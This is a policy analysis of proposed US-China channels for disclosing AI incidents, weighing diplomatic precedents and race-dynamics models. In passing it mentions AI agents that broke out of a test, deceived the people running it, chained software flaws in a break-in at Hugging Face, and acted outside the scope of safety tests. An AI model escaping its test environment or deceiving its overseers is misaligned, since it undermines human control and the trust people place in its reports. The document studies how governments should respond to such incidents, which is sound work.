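China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, killing three Chinese journalists, and Washington said it was a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline after both events went unanswered.

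American officials would have used the calls to offer explanations that Beijing was not ready to accept. China's leaders probably also wanted to settle their own position before talking, and silence was a way to show anger. A hotline can do little about either of these last two reasons for not answering.

The two defence ministries opened their own link, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Karson and Koh report that a call on it requires 48 hours' notice, so it is better suited to arranging a conversation than to giving a warning. China left it unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The second time, China declined a call with US defence secretary Lloyd Austin, saying that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere.

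Chinese strategists object to hotlines and similar safeguards, comparing them to a seat belt for a speeding driver. In their view, American ships and aircraft should not be operating so close to China at all, and a reliable way to manage accidents would encourage them to continue. Someone in Beijing could similarly argue that American companies may feel freer to test dangerous AI models if they expect a phone call to limit the damage.

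Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, American and Chinese officers meet, usually once a year, to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft and the rules for handling them. They can go through a near miss in detail without disclosing why a surveillance plane was there. The agreement didn't prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan, but the two sides held a special meeting under it that September to discuss how to avoid another.

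In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren regard the military meetings as proof that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks about shared risks. They attribute this to a regular schedule, a narrow scope and a sense on both sides that the talks are worthwhile. Their view is fair over a quarter of a century, but Beijing cancelled the meetings after Pelosi's visit. They did not resume until April 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts.

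It is harder to say whether the meetings made anyone safer. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The meetings were not taking place for much of that time, which might suggest that they had been useful. But if Chinese pilots were flying close on orders, to drive the Americans away, a better understanding of the rules would not have stopped them.

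### A plane crash and some satellites

Civil exchanges have been more durable. On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737 operated by China Eastern Airlines dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under international rules, the country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed and built it has a right to take part. American investigators helped their Chinese counterparts recover data from the flight recorders, and did some of the work at their own laboratory in Washington.

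China got the data from the flight recorders and the Americans learned what it contained, but the public learned much less. The Chinese authorities issued a preliminary statement in April 2022 that gave no cause. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials believed somebody in the cockpit had crashed the plane deliberately. On the first anniversary of the crash, the Chinese authorities published a short update instead of a final report.

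The exchange succeeded because the rules already set out who could attend and who was in charge, so neither government had to negotiate it in the middle of a disaster. But the newspaper story is a warning for AI. If a Chinese laboratory gave American specialists its transcripts after an accident, Beijing would have to expect the American press to publish an embarrassing account of them within weeks.

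Satellite operators have an even simpler reason to cooperate, since a collision scatters debris that can damage anyone's spacecraft. Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China without special clearance. NASA still exchanged orbital data with the Chinese space agency in early 2021 so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide. It also sent warnings when one of its satellites and a Chinese one were likely to pass too close in Earth orbit.

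A satellite collision warning needs to include only where the two objects are, when they will meet and which one will move. The sender doesn't have to explain what its satellite is for. The recipient can check the prediction with its own tracking equipment and has an obvious response, which may be to do nothing while the other satellite moves.

For years the United States warned China about possible satellite collisions and received no warnings in return. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who led NASA's work on keeping space usable, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just sent its first. The agency had offered to move its own satellite and recommended that the Americans not move theirs. China's growing number of satellites and better tracking probably mattered more than gratitude for the earlier warnings. Even so, if an American official sent China the first few AI warnings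 and received none for a year, that silence would not show that Beijing never intended to reply.

### What the successful exchanges had in common

| Exchange | Could the recipient use the information without trusting the sender? | How often did the two sides talk? | What happened when relations soured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of nuclear locks | Yes | Once | Nothing left to stop |
| Guarding nuclear material | Mostly | Regularly | Work with the weapons academy ended, while civilian work recovered |
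| Russian cyber lines | Only in part | Rarely on cyber matters | The working group stopped, while the older nuclear link survived |
| Leaders' and defence hotlines | No, when the message was an explanation | In crises | No answer |
| Maritime agreement | In part | Usually once a year | Meetings stopped for about 20 months |
| Crash investigation | Yes | As international rules required | Continued despite poor relations |
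| Satellite warnings | Yes, by tracking the objects | Whenever a collision seemed likely | Continued despite poor relations |

The most useful exchanges gave the recipient something its own engineers could test. Chinese specialists could check whether an alarm worked whether or not they trusted the US government, but the US apology for bombing a Chinese embassy included nothing they could check in the same way.

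Routine use also helped keep channels open, especially when officials used them for other business. The nuclear link between Washington and Moscow was still open in 2016 because officers constantly used it for arms control messages. The working group devoted to cyber security had been easy to cancel, and hardly anyone missed it. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022 even though they were routine, because it wanted to show its displeasure and cancelling a regular meeting is more visible than not answering the phone.

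Civilian exchanges seem to survive political trouble better than military ones. After the Cox Report, American specialists could return to China's civilian nuclear institutes long before anyone would discuss the weapons academy. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because civilian exchanges tend to cover easier subjects. No government gains from a satellite collision, while some gain from a risky interception at sea. Seven exchanges are also too few to tell whether an exchange lasted because it was well arranged or because its problem was easy.

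These exchanges needed the tolerance of politicians at home, even though they didn't depend on friendship between the two governments. The nuclear laboratories' programme had approved subjects, close supervision and willing scientists on both sides, but a spying scandal still ended it. An AI briefing would face a similar danger now that American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models. If Congress discovered such copying soon after a briefing, the officials who gave it would struggle to prove that the two were unconnected. They would need a precise record of what they had shared.

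### Where AI differs

The US government owned its nuclear weapons laboratories and decided what was secret there, so it could approve an exchange by itself. But private companies hold most of the information about an AI incident. Aviation is a closer precedent, because its investigation rules allow a manufacturer such as Boeing to send advisers with its government's representatives. The company's engineers can help without having to conduct diplomacy.

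In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to SpaceX, an American company. The United States replied that it knew of no attempt by China to contact it or SpaceX about the incidents before complaining. But the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so the United States could not disclaim responsibility for SpaceX. No similar treaty makes it responsible for OpenAI's agents, so China would have a weaker claim to an answer about an incident involving them.

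An AI warning needs to reach somebody who can act on it within hours, including at weekends. Nuclear specialists took about two years to get from their first workshops to a demonstration of alarms and accounting software, and satellite operators often have several days to decide whose satellite will move. But the break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. An American official who requested a call on the Defense Telephone Link when it began would have waited for two of those days.

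**Safety and capability.** Ding's distinction is harder to apply to AI than to locks on nuclear weapons. Developers often make a model safer by training it to follow instructions more faithfully, which also makes it more useful to customers and armies. A method for keeping an agent on task over thousands of steps might prevent an escape, but it could also make the agent better at hacking. Such methods resemble one-point safety, since explaining them fully also teaches the recipient how to build a better system.

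Other AI safety knowledge is more like the idea of a lock on a nuclear weapon. A laboratory advised to isolate hacking tests, or to let agents report broken tasks, can try this on its own systems within days, without asking to see anyone else's. By contrast, a nuclear engineer who hears how another country's warhead nearly went off cannot safely recreate the accident to check the story.

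## Is disclosure a good basis for bilateral AI talks?

The best-known American critics of the AI talks mostly object to where they might lead. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Donald Trump wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected calls to slow frontier development. He still agreed to the dialogue. Scott Bessent has ruled out a pause, and Michael Kratsios opposes any drift towards global governance. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls on technology exports and wants that subject kept out of the talks. Otherwise, he wants more from the talks than many of their supporters do. Brookings quotes him as hoping for safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

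Others doubt that the talks will achieve much. Dylan Welch, who wrote the German Marshall Fund article, expected little of the September summit because recent dealings with Beijing had produced mainly frustration. He still wanted the two governments to start building channels.

Someone who holds any of these views could still be unsure whether talks should be based on accounts of real accidents. The two governments could instead start by comparing how they test models or by negotiating limits on development.

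### The arguments for

Karson and Koh call a voluntary notification channel one of the lowest-cost tools available to either government. A briefing on the Hugging Face attack would also be easy to give, but it would add little unless the Americans went beyond the published reports, which is riskier. Beijing would learn much more from a briefing on an unpublished accident, but the Americans would also have much more to protect. It makes sense to practise on a public incident first because that is easier, but nobody should expect much from the first meeting.

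A second argument is that shared vulnerability can replace trust. The Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Center thinks the party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a new model. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do, as Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*.

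Countries that share a danger may not work together to reduce it, though. If the party thinks the danger comes from American laboratories, it will want Washington to restrain them and may see no reason to change anything at home. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) identifies a related problem in a mathematical model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. In one version, each state's precautions also protect its rival, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. If neither state knows how capable it is and the two are very hostile, each takes 45% fewer precautions when safety depends equally on both sides' care than when it depends only on the winner's, unless both were already being as careful as possible. Shared vulnerability is therefore a good basis for warnings, which the recipient acts on to protect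 itself, but a weaker one for restraint.

Talks could also show Washington what is going wrong in China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

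Chinese officials can read that remark too. If they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know very little. That summer, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. The advisers had arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models.

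It would be easier to start the talks with incidents that are already public. For example, the German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026. American specialists could learn a good deal about Chinese monitoring by asking how the behavior was detected.

Supporters also want the two sides to use the channel regularly. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and Karson and Koh recommend regular exchanges when there is no emergency. Staff would learn whom to ask for, how long replies take and which terms are hard to translate. The exchanges would need substance, because officials will stop reading a channel that carries only trivial messages. Public incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot in the summer of 2026 provided enough material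 for the two sides to discuss one a month without revealing any secrets. However, Beijing has cancelled routine meetings before to show displeasure, so regular use would do more to prevent neglect than to keep the channel open during a political dispute.

### The arguments against

Karson and Koh describe a major American worry that China may demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see the risk in roughly the same way, since neither would then use the channel as leverage. This works only if both want the channel about equally. The more eager side usually concedes more, and so far American officials have made most of the public requests.

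The record from September is reassuring. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the talks, as Stanciuc reported, and Beijing agreed to the channel anyway. China can demand concessions for attending a meeting or answering questions, but it would find it hard to demand them for receiving information, because Washington can send a notice whether or not anybody has agreed to reply.

Some researchers think a leading state should be willing to make concessions if it gets the right thing in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. But the leader in that model gets restraint in return for what it shares. Offering Beijing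 concessions to accept warnings that already serve its interests would be a bad bargain.

China could use a US disclosure as propaganda. State-led accounts there have already used the Hugging Face attack to make American AI look dangerous. An official briefing would give these accounts the authority of the US government, and a Chinese newspaper could report that Washington had admitted it could not control its own companies. A promise of confidentiality would help only while both sides kept it. Still, OpenAI's own reports gave Chinese media all the material they needed, and silence from American officials could not have prevented that. Pairing the Hugging Face briefing with a Chinese account of the ROME agent would make a one-sided headline harder to write.

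Each government would choose which incidents to disclose. China could report only harmless accidents, and the United States could omit incidents at companies it relies on for military work. If one government reported few incidents, the other could not tell whether few had occurred or whether some had been concealed.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) shows why even honest warnings can give a distorted picture. (Ding is a finance researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, not the Jeffrey Ding who studied nuclear safety.) In his model, a laboratory with solid evidence of a danger cannot warn people without hinting to a competitor that it has made progress. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In one numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories with such evidence report it, compared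 with 28% of the others.

A warning still helps protect networks even if the sender has hidden other incidents. Selective sharing does more harm when officials use the reports to judge how common accidents are or which country is more careful. Ding recommends combining voluntary warnings with confidential records that companies must give to an overseer. Neither government is likely to show such records to the other, but each could at least say how many it holds.

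Sharing incident reports with China could lead companies to keep weaker records. An engineer who knows that a report could end up in a Chinese ministry may prefer to phone a colleague and write nothing down. A company might also run fewer dangerous tests, so less would be known about what its models can do. Companies already face these pressures in the United States. The Center for American Progress notes that state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Those investigations probably worry the company's lawyers more than a diplomatic briefing would. Foreign disclosure would mainly add to companies' fears about trade secrets. Asking for their consent would ease those fears, but it would also let them block reports that were merely embarrassing. A legal duty to keep logs, regardless of who might read them, would address weak record-keeping more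 directly.

Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). A week before the September summit, a group of House members also called for AI diplomacy (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The summit instead produced a hotline for reporting accidents with models that neither country has agreed to limit. Having the hotline may reduce the pressure on a president to negotiate anything harder.

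The hotline probably did not displace a stronger agreement in 2026. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The objection would be more serious under a president willing to accept limits. One way to meet it is to attach a small obligation to each alert, such as answering the other side's written questions within two weeks.

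### Could disclosure speed up the race?

A warning about an AI accident also reveals what the system can do. If the United States disclosed an accident, Beijing might respond by urging its own laboratories to go faster, which would make another accident more likely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how information can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

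A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 minus e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins. A high μ means ability matters a lot relative to cutting corners.

The paper compares three situations, which differ in what the teams know about ability. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

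| What each team knows | Strong enmity, ability counts for a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder enmity, ability counts for little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know its own or its rival's ability cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it win. If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If both abilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are and how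 much ability matters.

Armstrong and his colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their formulas suggest that the effect on trust could matter more than the information itself. In the first column, making both abilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%, but if the exchange also halved the enmity, the risk would fall to 23%. An exchange that makes the two sides less hostile could therefore be worth some leakage, though no single briefing will halve the enmity between Washington and Beijing.

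In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues made the race less certain by giving the weaker state some chance. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state's chance of winning is:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state about a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 20. Cutting corners is more tempting when m is 20, because a little extra speed raises the chance of winning much more.

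This changes the conclusion about openness. With enmity at 0.9 and ability ranging up to 1.44, public knowledge of both states' abilities is safer than private knowledge as long as m is below about 6. A state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks, and two states that learn they are close gain little by cutting corners. When m is higher, close rivals cut far more corners, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.

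The paper illustrates this with two episodes from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, genuinely demonstrated a close rival's ability, and it set off the space race. These cases illustrate the paper's model and do not test it, but they suggest that American briefers should not exaggerate what the Hugging Face agents could do to make an impression.

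Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that states confident of rapid progress probably think the race is decisive. Writing in 2023, they regarded talk of imminent human-level AI as hype. Progress since then has been so fast that both governments could reasonably think small leads matter a great deal, and news about capability does the most harm in those conditions. China's position as the follower also matters, because in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard waits to catch up before it uses a risky technology, but a capable and very hostile one may take the risk earlier.

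### Danger and capability

The teams in both race models already know how likely a given level of care is to end in disaster, and are unsure only about ability. So neither model describes a meeting where Chinese officials learn that AI agents can break out of a test and deceive the people running it.

Information about capability covers what a system can do and how far ahead its developer is, while information about danger covers how easily people lose control of such systems, how much damage follows and why the safeguards fail. In the one result from Emery-Xu and colleagues that bears on danger, raising the average damage from a disaster makes a race safer, or at least no riskier. A briefing that convinced Beijing that accidents would be worse than it had thought should have a similar effect.

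Most incidents contain both kinds of information. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue, which is almost entirely information about danger. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used several in sequence, which is information of both kinds.

An example with invented numbers shows why the mixture matters. Suppose that a rival races if its gain from speed exceeds its expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by a loss of 100. A briefing raises the rival's estimate of that chance from 5% to 15%.

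| | Gain from speed | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 8 | 5% | 5 | Race |
| After a briefing that reveals little about capability | 12 | 15% | 15 | Stop |
| After a briefing that reveals much more about capability | 18 | 15% | 15 | Race |

The gain rises because the rival has learned that a faster programme could achieve more than it had thought. In the last row, the gain exceeds the expected loss by 3, as it did at the start, so the briefing fails to stop the rival from racing but does not make it any keener. If the briefing had raised the gain to 25, the difference would be 10, and the rival would have a much stronger reason to spend more and test less. The Americans should therefore say as much as they can about the danger and leave out whatever makes speed look more rewarding.

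The 15% is not a forecast, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes the same risk of catastrophe for a government that chooses to race. In that model, the decision also depends on how much the winner gains over the loser, which can range from nothing to everything.

The example also assumes that the rival can avoid the whole risk by stopping, which China probably cannot. Suppose that 10 of the 15 percentage points come from American laboratories, which will race whatever Beijing does. Stopping would remove only the other 5 points, which is worth 5 to China, so China would race even if its gain from racing had stayed at 8. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, companies would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, the result is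 a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. Bessent gave much the same reason for ruling out a pause. Both governments may therefore keep racing even if evidence of danger persuades them that the race is a bad idea.

Safety advice raises a different problem. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states may take more risks with a safer technology, which can offset some of the benefit. Suppose the real chance of disaster was 15% all along and American advice cuts it to 7%. A rival that stands to gain 8 would then race, because its expected loss is only 7. But this race is about half as dangerous as the one it would have run in ignorance, so the advice was still worth giving.

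### When the sender chooses whether to warn

Ding's model is closer to a real disclosure because the laboratory decides whether to issue a warning and its competitor draws conclusions from that decision. In his main numerical example, the competitor gains 10 by speeding up if the laboratory is advanced, and nothing if it is not. Speeding up also reduces the competitor's payoff by 3, and by another 3 for the added risk once the warning has confirmed the danger.

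If laboratories had to publish every such finding, a warning would have a 70% chance of coming from an advanced laboratory. The competitor could then expect to gain 7 and lose 6 by speeding up. But advanced laboratories often keep quiet when they have the choice, so a voluntary warning has only a 60% chance of coming from one. The expected gain then equals the loss, and the competitor speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it sped up every time, more advanced laboratories would stop sending warnings, and speeding up after the remaining ones would not be worthwhile.

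Warnings can still make everyone safer, because other organisations use them to repair their systems. Ding proves that warnings always have this effect in his model when the sender's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a sender would accept the competitive disadvantage only if the repairs did more good than the competitor's reaction did harm. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. When Ding raises the sender's total benefit from 4 to 7, the competitor speeds up after every warning and the overall risk of an accident rises. The guarantee therefore applies to a government that sends an alert because it fears the accident, but may not apply to one that wants credit for a diplomatic success.

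Ding also considers a confidential route for reporting a problem to the people who can fix it, hidden from the competitor. In his example, adding this route cuts the share of public warnings that provoke the competitor from 61% to about 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Laboratories already have such a route when they report a flaw to the software's maker. The AI incident channel cannot be hidden from the competitor in this way, because the Chinese agencies that protect networks belong to the same government that wants Chinese laboratories to catch up.

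Some evidence suggests that AI companies react quickly to news of a rival's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours did not include a safety warning, so the episode shows only that news of progress can speed up a competitor. It is harder to show that a safety warning has had the same effect. OpenAI expanded its programme for giving security specialists access to its models soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, but Ding accepts that public records cannot establish a connection.

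### Four designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brookings and the Center for American Progress have each proposed a way to organise the exchange. The table compares their plans with what the two governments have agreed.

| | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Brookings | Center for American Progress | Official channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Alerts, regular exchanges and reviews after incidents | Regular comparison of safety methods | A briefing, followed by talks on pacing AI development | Alerts, alongside a separate dialogue |
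| Role of incident details | Central | Occasional | Opening evidence | Not yet defined |
| Commitments | None that anyone can enforce | None, as each side acts for its own reasons | Five agreed results, with possible limits later | To set up the channel and keep talking |
| Subjects kept out | Blame, intelligence and hostile acts by states | Export controls, access to American models and pressure on open models | Long arguments about distillation and export controls | Export controls |
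| Main weakness | Needs steady cooperation from Beijing | May seem abstract without real accidents | The request may cast doubt on the evidence | No published rules |

The institute's design has two parts. Karson and Koh describe the alerts, and Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The official agreement sets no regular occasion for technical briefings, and the reviews would provide one. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to host the channel because political disputes disrupt military contacts first, while Godek and Elmgren include military specialists in their dialogue. These ideas are compatible if accidents with weapons go through the existing defence channels.

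Brookings proposes disclosure without bargaining. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and would adopt whatever it found useful without waiting for the other, so neither would have to make concessions. But test methods can reveal more about capability than a short incident report does. Brookings published its plan on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The plan's first list of risks covers cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and unreliable software, and mentions keeping models inside safe environments only as a way to reduce those risks. A dialogue on that list could easily return to the general discussion that failed to interest the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

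Of the four plans, only the one from the Center for American Progress is aimed at the problem that each country will slow down only if the other does. The think tank also sees some benefit in publishing American research on keeping AI under control even if China did not reciprocate, since safer Chinese models would be good for Americans too. However, none of the plan's five proposed results would let one country check whether the other had slowed down, and *Racing to Ruin* predicts a war of attrition without such checks. The order of events is another weakness, because a Chinese official who is asked to slow down after an alarming briefing has an obvious reason to suspect that the Americans chose the evidence to suit the request.

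The official arrangement requires the least of either side. It combines an alert line like the one Karson and Koh proposed with an exchange of testing practices like the one Brookings wanted. It is still only an outline, and the Treasury's published remarks of 11 November did not give a start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

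The smallest useful addition would be the review that Godek and Elmgren describe, held after each serious incident. Specialists could explain what happened and answer questions without either government having to agree to anything else that day. Political leaders could discuss pacing at a separate meeting, so that Chinese specialists could judge the evidence on its own merits.

The Center for American Progress might object that time is short and that a briefing without a request would waste it. But a request that Beijing consider slowing down would have come from a delegation led by Bessent, who had publicly dismissed the idea less than two weeks earlier.
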